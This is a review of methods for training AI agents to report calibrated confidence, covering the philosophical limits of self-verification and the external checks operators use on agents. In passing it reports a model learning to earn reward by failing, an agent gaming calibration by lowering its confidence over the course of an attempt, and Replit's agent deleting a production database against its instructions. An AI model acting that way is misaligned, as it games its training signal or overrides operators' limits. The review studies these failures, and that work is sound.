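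Doubling the weight on squared error reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on hard questions, as the calculation predicts. But the calculation doesn't predict when a model will learn to increase its reward by failing. The same change reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed it on another, even on problems the model usually got wrong.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a simpler way to discourage guessing, a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They prove that a weighted average of such quizzes over different values of t rewards a model both for reporting its confidence honestly and for doing its best to answer correctly. Damani and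 colleagues' reward is one such average, with weight 2(1 − t) on each value of t.

### Results on questions

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither.

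| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

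RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. The model's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones improved less. Its Brier score of 0.21 is only about 10% lower than the 0.235 it would get by giving every answer 62% confidence, which matches its accuracy.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not the written analysis. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

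*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to questions with several plausible answers, such as medical diagnoses. The model gives three candidate answers, each with a confidence figure, and the training averages the squared errors of those figures. On the diagnosis task, the three candidates included more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from an RLCR model, but the first candidate was right less often (43% against 55%).

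### The cost in accuracy

RLCR reduced accuracy more when other researchers tested it than in the original experiments. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that it scored two points lower than correctness-only training on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, and more than seven points lower (52.1% against 59.5%) with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own variant also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With this variant, the Llama model scored about three points lower than with correctness-only training.

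Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises the model's average confidence, which needs to fall if the model is overconfident. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns where the reward is highest, not how training gets there. Ma and colleagues' derivation holds accuracy fixed when working out the calibration step, but in practice a gain in accuracy would itself reduce overconfidence.

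Their remedy applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the confidence figure. Part of the target for that figure is the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question. If three of eight attempts are right, the target moves towards 37.5%, which is a steadier signal than a single attempt marked right or wrong. On five mathematics tests, the calibration error of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while its accuracy was about the same as with correctness-only training.

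Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, changed the reward itself. Under RLCR, a right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, exactly what a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns. Their reward keeps the two apart:

- Right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is always at least 1.
- Wrong answer: −β₂q², which is never above 0.

Success therefore increases the reward even when the model expects to fail. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the calibration terms. Averaging over success and failure as before shows that reporting its true confidence maximizes the model's expected reward only if β₁ and β₂ are equal.

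### Supervised training on confidence

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to use a proper scoring rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had a model answer a question, then read off the probability it gave to each confidence figure from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the probability of stating i%, the training minimises

L = Σ wᵢ(Y − i/100)²

The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure nearest to its true chance of being right. The training scores the model's confidence in an answer it has already given, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing a worse answer.

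The training used 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Averaged over HotpotQA and four question sets not in the training data, the error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. The improvement was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average error fell from 0.38 to 0.29.

The trained Llama model was also slightly better than GPT-4o at rating GPT-4o's answers (AUROC 0.63 against 0.59). Much of what it learned in training was therefore not specific to its own answers.

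Damani and colleagues' separate classifier, another supervised method, allows a more direct comparison with RLCR. On mathematics, the two had the same calibration error (0.10), but the classifier was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR did better on new tasks and needs only one model, whereas the classifier is a second model of the same size that has to run after the first.

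### Scoring every step of an agent's attempt

A question has one answer to mark, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Many different actions may be reasonable at a given step, so it is hard to mark each one right or wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara therefore trained an agent to predict at every step whether the whole attempt would succeed. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, and its training worked as follows:

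1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step, it writes an action and its confidence that the attempt will succeed.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in it gets that label.
3. The Brier reward scores each step's confidence c against the label: r = 1 − (c − Y)².
4. The training compares the step with the averages for the group of six attempts, Ȳ and r̄: A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄).
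5. It makes the text of steps with a positive A more likely and the text of steps with a negative A less likely.

Suppose two of the six attempts succeed, all six have the same number of steps, and the agent states 40% confidence at every step. The reward r is 0.64 for steps in the successful attempts and 0.84 for steps in the failed ones, and the average is about 0.77. A is then 0.53 for the successful steps and −0.27 for the failed ones, so training favours what the agent did in the successful attempts. If the agent had stated 10% at one step in a failed attempt, that step's r would have been 0.99 and its A about −0.12, so training would have discouraged it less. Over many tasks, this teaches the agent to state lower confidence in attempts that fail.

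The actual reward also includes a small bonus for writing the figure in the right format and another that keeps the figures from all becoming 0% or 100%.

### Results on recorded attempts

Hathidara first used recordings of the untrained agent in three simulated environments: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Each task had only one recorded attempt, so this version scored the model's confidence against that attempt's outcome and separately rewarded the model for repeating the recorded action.

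| Predictor of success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy after training* | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

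*AUROC on recordings held back from training. \*The ALFWorld figure comes from an earlier stage of training than the others.*

Part of the improvement in the first two rows comes from learning to give a confidence figure at all. The untrained model often left it out, and Hathidara counted a missing figure as 50%. On steps where the untrained model gave one, its AUROC was already 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. The WebShop results are based on only about 20 successful steps.

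A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output beat the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. A successful attempt ends when the agent reaches its goal, while a failing one can run to the step limit, so late steps come mostly from failures. An agent can therefore score well by lowering its confidence as an attempt goes on. After Hathidara adjusted for this statistically, the trained confidence still predicted success better than chance in all three environments, but the untrained confidence was close to guessing.

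Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next pieces of text. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training then cut average entropy in ALFWorld from 0.145 to 0.025. In TextWorld and WebShop, the AUROC for predicting success from low entropy fell below 0.5, so the model's text tended to be more predictable on steps from failed attempts than on steps from successful ones. An operator who used token probabilities as a warning signal would have to retest them after any such training.

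The choice of scoring rule made little difference. Hathidara trained the WebShop agent with six different rules, and the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping margins of error. Without any confidence reward, it was 0.56. Even scoring by the plain gap between confidence and outcome, which isn't a proper rule, gave 0.84. But AUROC measures only how the confidence figures are ranked, so this doesn't show that an improper rule would produce accurate percentages. The method of turning rewards into updates mattered more. With a different rule and the spread bonus, comparing each attempt with the average of the others gave AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while comparing it with the average of the whole group gave 0.61 and 0.68.

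### Recognising hard tasks and failing attempts

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the confidence reward. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 were about what they would have got by always stating the base rate.

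One version of the reward made perfect calibration impossible because it included a bonus for avoiding extreme figures. If the real chance of success is p, the agent gets the highest expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4, which is 18% when p is 5%. The agent trained with this reward stated 16% on average.

To find out whether the agent was recognising easy tasks, lowering its confidence as attempts went on, or noticing that a particular attempt was going well, Hathidara changed which steps to compare:

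| AUROC over the first three steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All successful steps against all failed steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Comparing tasks by their average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Comparing attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

*The ranges cover the four versions of the reward.*

Comparing only the first three steps removes the advantage of knowing the step number, which alone scores 0.50 there. An agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.71 in the first row, so learning the format explains little of the gain.

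The agent improved mainly at telling tasks apart. Hathidara had decided in advance to judge the method by the last row, but none of the four versions improved it significantly. The trained agent also ranked tasks better at the first step, before any feedback from the environment, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70, up from 0.56. The untrained agent mostly estimated 50% at that point.

This training could help an operator decide which tasks to hand to a person before the agent starts work. It helps less if the operator can wait until the agent has taken three steps. If the agent continued only with the half of the tasks that looked most promising at that point, 36% of attempts would succeed without the training and 35% to 36% with it. The training also helps little in deciding whether to abandon an attempt and retry the task.

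Live training in TextWorld gave a more promising result. The AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. But an agent trained only on format did at least as well over those steps, so the confidence reward may not have caused the gain.

### New tasks and larger models

Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on new tasks. Lee and Lee found errors of 0.20 to 0.28 on new tasks after training on mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2022 with models trained to predict their own success on trivia questions.

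A good result on one new task can also be a coincidence. The model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on every kind of question. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

Xuan and colleagues found that training a model to use a tool can make it more or less overconfident, depending on the tool. They compared a small Qwen model that answered from memory with one trained to use a tool, and measured average confidence on questions that both got wrong. Training with a search tool raised this confidence from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions, while training with a tool for running code lowered it from 97% to 87% on a set of competition mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to search results being noisy and code results being exact. The tasks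 also differed, so the tools may not fully explain the result.

Calibration training cut the search agents' calibration error by up to 68%. The training used a stored copy of Wikipedia, and the improvement carried over to live web search, though this changed the source more than the task.

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller and weaker than the leading commercial agents. Stronger models may also gain less. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training, although the error on new tasks fell to 0.17. Hathidara repeated the live ALFWorld training with a 14-billion-parameter model, and its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. Too few tasks had both successful and failed attempts to test whether the larger model could tell the two apart on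 the same task.

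## What self-reference rules out

Training improves a model's forecasts by comparing them with results. A system that tried to skip this comparison and establish by reasoning alone that its judgement is sound would face three separate problems, however well it reasoned. A consistent proof system can't certify that everything it proves is true, a forecast can change the outcome it describes, and faulty judgement can pass a test that is marked using the same judgement.

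### Why a proof system can't certify itself

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. One example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Systems at least this strong can express statements about their own proofs by encoding them as statements about numbers. Let Prov(A) stand for "this system proves A". To certify itself, the system would have to prove, for every statement A,

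Prov(A) → A

which means "if this system proves A, then A is true". Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, states that a consistent system of this strength can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. The guarantee is therefore missing wherever it would be useful.

When the statement A is "0 = 1", the claim "if this system proves A, then A" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

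*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof of Löb's theorem, which relies on a sentence that refers to itself. According to the theorem, if the system has proved "if C is provable, then C is true" for some statement C, then it can also prove C.

1. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then C is true."
2. If the system proved L, it could also prove that L is provable, and from these two it could derive C. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then C is provable".
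3. Combining this with the starting assumption, it proves "if L is provable, then C is true".
4. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
5. It can now prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it proves C.

The argument holds for any statement C, so a system that could certify all its proofs in this way would prove every statement, including the false ones.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may act only after proving a certain statement A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though the result of the check is already known. It can't rely on its own future work either, because it might have a short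 proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

Letting the machine act once it has proved that A is provable solves the problem for the assistant, but Weaver shows that it doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove that it can prove A for each number separately, without being able to prove that A holds for all numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has a similar gap. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms, and can also prove that such a proof always exists. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is consistent if every finite set of its axioms is. But to get from "each finite set can be proved consistent" to "each finite set is consistent", ZFC would need the assumption that what it proves is true.

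### A logic that endorses its own theorems

Weaver's solution adds a weaker endorsement than truth. A statement is "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The extended system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also has an axiom stating that its main axioms are assertible. It can then prove that each step of a proof preserves assertibility, and therefore that all its theorems are assertible.

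The system avoids a contradiction over the sentence "This sentence is not assertible" because it has no rule for inferring "true" from "assertible". If the sentence were true, the system could infer that it is assertible, which contradicts the sentence, so the system proves that it is false. With the missing rule, the system could also infer that the sentence, being false, is not assertible. But that is what the sentence claims, so it would be both true and false.

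The system also omits the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility. If it assumed that every sentence either is or isn't assertible, it could prove that a contradiction is assertible.

For a machine to benefit, its designers would have to let it act on statements it has proved to be assertible. Weaver proves that this is safe for ordinary statements about numbers if the original axioms are true, because the system will then never prove that a false statement of this kind is assertible. But the system's proof that all its theorems are assertible can't persuade anyone who doubts the axioms, since a system with contradictory axioms proves every statement, including that one.

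### Error rates need no such proof

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from estimating how often it is wrong. Suppose an agent estimates that 93% of its file writes take effect. It can't deduce from this estimate that any particular write took effect, so the estimate doesn't supply the assumption that the proof of Löb's theorem needs. The agent can also revise the estimate when a write fails. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* likewise suggests that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to methods that produce revisable estimates.

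Löb's theorem also has little bearing on most of what present agents need to know about their work. For example, an agent finds out whether a folder exists by checking the disk, not by proving a theorem of arithmetic.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of success can affect how the agent works. Suppose an agent works carelessly and succeeds 40% of the time if it forecasts at least 50%. If it forecasts less than 50%, it works carefully and succeeds 80% of the time. Let q be the forecast and s(q) the resulting chance of success. A correct forecast would need s(q) = q, but there isn't one:

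- If q is 50% or more, the chance of success is 40%, so the forecast is too high.
- If q is below 50%, the chance of success is 80%, so the forecast is too low.

More self-knowledge wouldn't help. The agent could know both success rates exactly and still have no correct number to state.

This also undermines the guarantee behind proper scoring rules, which assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the result. An agent trained only on the Brier score would do best by forecasting 50%, for an average penalty of 0.25, and would succeed 40% of the time. With an added reward of 1 for success, as in Damani and colleagues' method, it would do better by forecasting just under 50%. At 49%, it would succeed 80% of the time and its average reward would be about 0.54, compared with 0.15 at 50%. The agent trained with the added reward is more useful, but neither agent's forecast is accurate.

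The sudden jump at 50% causes the problem. If s(q), the chance of success given a forecast q, varies continuously with q, a correct forecast always exists. Since s(q) lies between 0 and 1, the gap s(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1. A continuous gap must therefore equal zero for some q, and that forecast is correct.

For example, suppose the agent becomes careless gradually, so that its chance of success falls in a straight line from 80% at a forecast of 45% to 40% at a forecast of 55%. A forecast of 52% is then correct:

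s(0.52) = 0.80 − 4 × (0.52 − 0.45) = 0.52

The agent still has to find this number. If it starts at 50% and always states the success rate that its last forecast produced, it will move to 60% and then alternate between 40% and 80%. If it instead moves only a tenth of the way toward that rate each time, it will settle at 52%.

There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose confidence helps, so that the agent succeeds 80% of the time if it forecasts at least 50% and 30% of the time otherwise. Forecasts of 30% and 80% are then both correct and perfectly calibrated, although anyone relying on the agent would prefer it to forecast 80%.

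Developers can avoid these effects by keeping the forecast away from the agent that does the work, as Barkan and colleagues did in their first experiment by using separate sessions. But the forecast can still change the outcome if an operator uses it to decide how much help to give.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that handles forecasts about itself. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a separate process supplies newly proved theorems. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A method is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

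The algorithm can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, including a purer version of the careless agent's problem. The sentence "On day n, this sentence will have a probability below 80%" is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below 80% that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, over a series of such sentences, one for each day, the probabilities converge on 80%. They end up so close that no efficient trader can exploit which side of 80% they fall on.

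The same idea would let the careless agent's forecasts be well calibrated on average, although each one would still be wrong. If the forecasts stayed extremely close to 50% but fell just below it a quarter of the time, the agent's overall success rate would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct their algorithm using a more general version of the argument about continuous success rates. They require traders to change their orders continuously as prices change. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees that some set of prices gives a trader no profitable trade, even when there are many statements to price at once.

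Their self-trust theorem concerns how the algorithm's present beliefs relate to its later ones. Roughly, it states that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is a statement and P_later(φ) is the probability the algorithm will give it on some later day. The left side is the probability the algorithm gives φ now, assuming that its later probability will be above p. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". So if the algorithm assumes that it will later be more than 95% sure of a statement, it should be at least about 95% sure now, even if it thinks the statement unlikely without that assumption.

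The exact theorem makes an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ is false, so the algorithm should not defer to its later belief. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability passes p. The algorithm can then trust its later beliefs in general while recognising that they will be wrong in cases like this.

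The theorem guarantees this trust only eventually, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theorem also doesn't give the algorithm a way around Gödel's theorem. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic comes to expect that a search of any given computable length will find no contradiction in Peano arithmetic. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the probability the inductor assigns to there being no contradiction at all never approaches 100%.

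### When a faculty checks itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reason to show that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave this problem its modern name. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source using premises that come from that source. For example, someone might test eyesight by taking many reports of what people saw, looking again to check each one, and finding that 97% were right. A person who doubted eyesight would have no reason to accept the premises of this argument, even though the conclusion isn't one of them.

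The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a well-known case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne has never tested whether her fuel gauge is accurate. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows about the tank, and concludes that the gauge was right that day. After many days she has a perfect record for the gauge and infers that it is reliable, although a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same record.

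Barnett (2013), in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, distinguishes Roxanne's method, bootstrapping, from self-verification, which means asking a source directly whether it is reliable. In Barnett's example, an island has knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", and the islander says yes. A knave would also say yes, and so would a fool half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the chance that the islander is a knight from 33% to only 40%.

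An AI agent can make either mistake. If it counts its own "done" messages as successes, it is bootstrapping like Roxanne. If it answers "90%" when asked how reliable it is, that answer is no better evidence than the islander's unless someone has tested such answers. Evidence can support a source's reliability only to the extent that a faulty source would have produced something different. Titelbaum discusses this problem in *Tell Me You Love Me* as "no-lose" epistemology, where an investigation cannot count against its conclusion.

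Self-checks can still catch some faults. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision failed at random, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. A systematic fault could leave those beliefs consistent. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and an erratic agent changes its answer to a repeated question 30% of the time. If it were asked ten questions twice, it would repeat all ten answers only about 3% of the time. If erratic faults were the only kind, ten consistent answers would raise the chance that the agent is sound from 50% to 97%. If half of faulty agents were instead consistently wrong, the chance would rise only to 66%. More repetition would barely help, because a consistently wrong agent would keep repeating its answers. A check that shared the agent's fault would miss it for the same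 reason.

### Can anyone avoid trusting themselves?

Some philosophers reply that a ban on circular support would rule out too much. If people had to establish that a source was reliable before using it, they would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. Alston argues that this regress has to stop somewhere. A person can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that sight is reliable, so a track record based on sight can justify trusting it. But Alston later acknowledged that believers in crystal balls can make the same argument. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, they can use its record to show that it is, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust it.

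Crispin Wright proposes that people are entitled to take some things for granted without evidence, because inquiry would otherwise be impossible. Duncan Pritchard objects that this gives people a practical reason to trust their faculties, but no reason to think those faculties are reliable. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) summarises a different defence by Michael Bergmann, who concedes that circular beliefs can't answer doubts about a person's faculties, but argues that people don't normally have such doubts.

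Bergmann's defence doesn't carry over well to AI agents, because their users do have specific reasons to doubt them, such as the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured. Once someone has reason to doubt a source, the source's own testimony can't remove that doubt. For example, an agent that often misreads error messages can't show that it read them correctly by reading them again. The debate is unsettled even for human faculties. Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that accepting circular arguments as justification has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution is completely satisfactory.

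But these defences are mainly about what Alston calls basic sources, where every good argument for a source's reliability must draw on the source itself. Human sense perception is probably one. A camera could confirm that a goldfinch was outside the window, but someone would still have to look at the photograph. An agent is in a similar position, because it must use the same model to interpret any test result it receives. The operator, however, can inspect the disk without relying on the agent's judgement.

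Barnett argues, with qualifications, that trusting a questionable source without prior reason to think it reliable is a mistake whatever the subject, and that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a source about itself. On this view, an agent's estimate of its own reliability can be useful evidence once someone has tested how accurate such estimates are. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* goes further and argues that even a witness's own testimony can help in judging the witness, if there is a lot of it and the listener examines it critically.

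### Estimates that outcomes can correct

An agent can still estimate its reliability from a log of outcomes, as in the earlier example of 930 successful file writes out of 1,000. It doesn't have to prove that its reasoning is sound, and if a separate program checked the writes, the evidence doesn't come from the agent's own reports. The margin of sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate covers only one kind of action under particular conditions, and further results can show it is wrong.

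Even a perfect record doesn't guarantee that an agent is reliable. If all of 300 independent writes take effect, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. This result is only weak evidence about writes on a different operating system. The estimate may also stop being true if the agent reads the result and becomes less careful, and the operator would then have to start counting again.

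## How self-assessment differs from the checks operators use

When a separate program counts how many of an agent's file writes took effect, the operator is using an external check. This is any test, record, limit or review that doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement. Operators use six main kinds:

- Permission limits are rules that the surrounding software enforces. For example, a database account may be able to read rows but not delete them.
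- Tests with known answers are practice tasks whose correct results someone worked out in advance.
- Logs and state records are what the environment itself stores, such as the files on a disk or a bank's list of payments.
- Review by another model means that a second AI system judges the work.
- Human approval means that an action waits until a person agrees to it.
- Outside evaluators are people from another organisation who examine a system or its developer's claims about it.

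| | Source of evidence | Who sets the pass condition | Faults shared with the agent | Incentives | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The agent's record and internal state | Usually the agent | All of them | Training may reward claims of success | Usually one action or task |
| Permission limits | The command | The operator, in advance | None, but the settings can be wrong | None of their own | One action |
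| Tests with known answers | Results on prepared tasks | The test's author | Few, but the answers can be wrong | Developers want high scores | A track record |
| Logs and state records | The environment | Whoever writes the postcondition | None, if the agent can't edit them | None of their own | Either |
| Another model | The agent's record, sometimes the environment | Whoever writes the instructions | Many, if the models are similar | Depends on its training | Usually one task |
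| Human approval | Often the agent's own summary | The person | Any errors in the summary | Pressure to approve quickly | One action |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer lets them see | The evaluator, sometimes using the developer's thresholds | Few | They may need the developer's cooperation | A track record |

### What each kind of check can detect

Permission limits, unlike instructions, don't depend on the model's judgment. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that Replit's agent deleted a production database in 2025 even though its instructions forbade it. An account without deletion rights would have blocked the command. But limits can also hinder self-assessment. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent's own commands had apparently sent files outside the project folder, and security settings kept it from searching for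 them there.

Self-assessment can draw on facts that an external check never receives. Suppose an agent reads a blurred invoice, hesitates between $1,250 and $1,520, and enters $1,520. A program that compares the database with the agent's command will find a match. Unless someone looks at the invoice again, only the agent's doubt could reveal the problem. An agent can also comment on an action that nobody has tried before, when there are no past results to consult. But it can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its record, such as software that alters a command after the agent sends it.

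External checks can be wrong too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says so will look overconfident. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test. When another group, Rabanser and colleagues, dropped those tasks, many agents' measured calibration improved.

A second model adds little if it only rereads the same record. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reviewer gains from tools for gathering its own evidence. They collected 516 recorded runs on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For all but the search tasks, they replayed each run so that the reviewer could inspect the result. They scored the verdicts by F1, which combines the share of accepted work that was correct with the share of correct work that the reviewer accepted.

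Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. These gains are large, but F1 can overstate how well a lenient reviewer judges. If half the runs were successes, a reviewer that accepted every run would score 0.67. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 at medium effort and 0.74 at high effort. Letting DeepSeek-V3.2 take more steps to inspect the environment raised its scores.

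### Measuring reliability over many runs

Tests usually report one number, the share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics in four groups, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
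| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Stated confidence enters only the three predictability metrics. Researchers can measure the other nine without asking the agent for its opinion.

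Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs of one task that succeed. A task that the agent solves in all of five runs, or in none, scores 1. One that it solves in four runs scores 0.36, and one that it solves in three scores 0.04.

Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks, so its consistency is 1, and an operator can learn which tasks to give it. The second solves each task in three out of five runs, so its consistency is 0.04. Its results look random, and if they are, it couldn't predict before starting which runs will succeed, even with perfect self-knowledge.

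Rabanser and colleagues score robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal rate, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.75. For safety, they multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 2% of tasks would score 0.98. Because an agent can score this high despite a catastrophic violation, they leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate requirement.

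Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, and they measure predictability as 1 minus the Brier score. They describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but an agent that succeeds nearly every time can get a good Brier score just by always stating its base rate of success.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were the 26 sound ones from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and files. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, they made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. They asked the agent for a confidence figure after it had finished.

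Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways of solving a task.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An operator could therefore trust the newer models' average confidence more, but could not pick out their failures much better. The evidence covers only two sets of tasks, each run with a single harness. A language model judged the safety violations.

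Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before they deploy an agent outside a test environment, and stricter ones if nobody will review its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without review.

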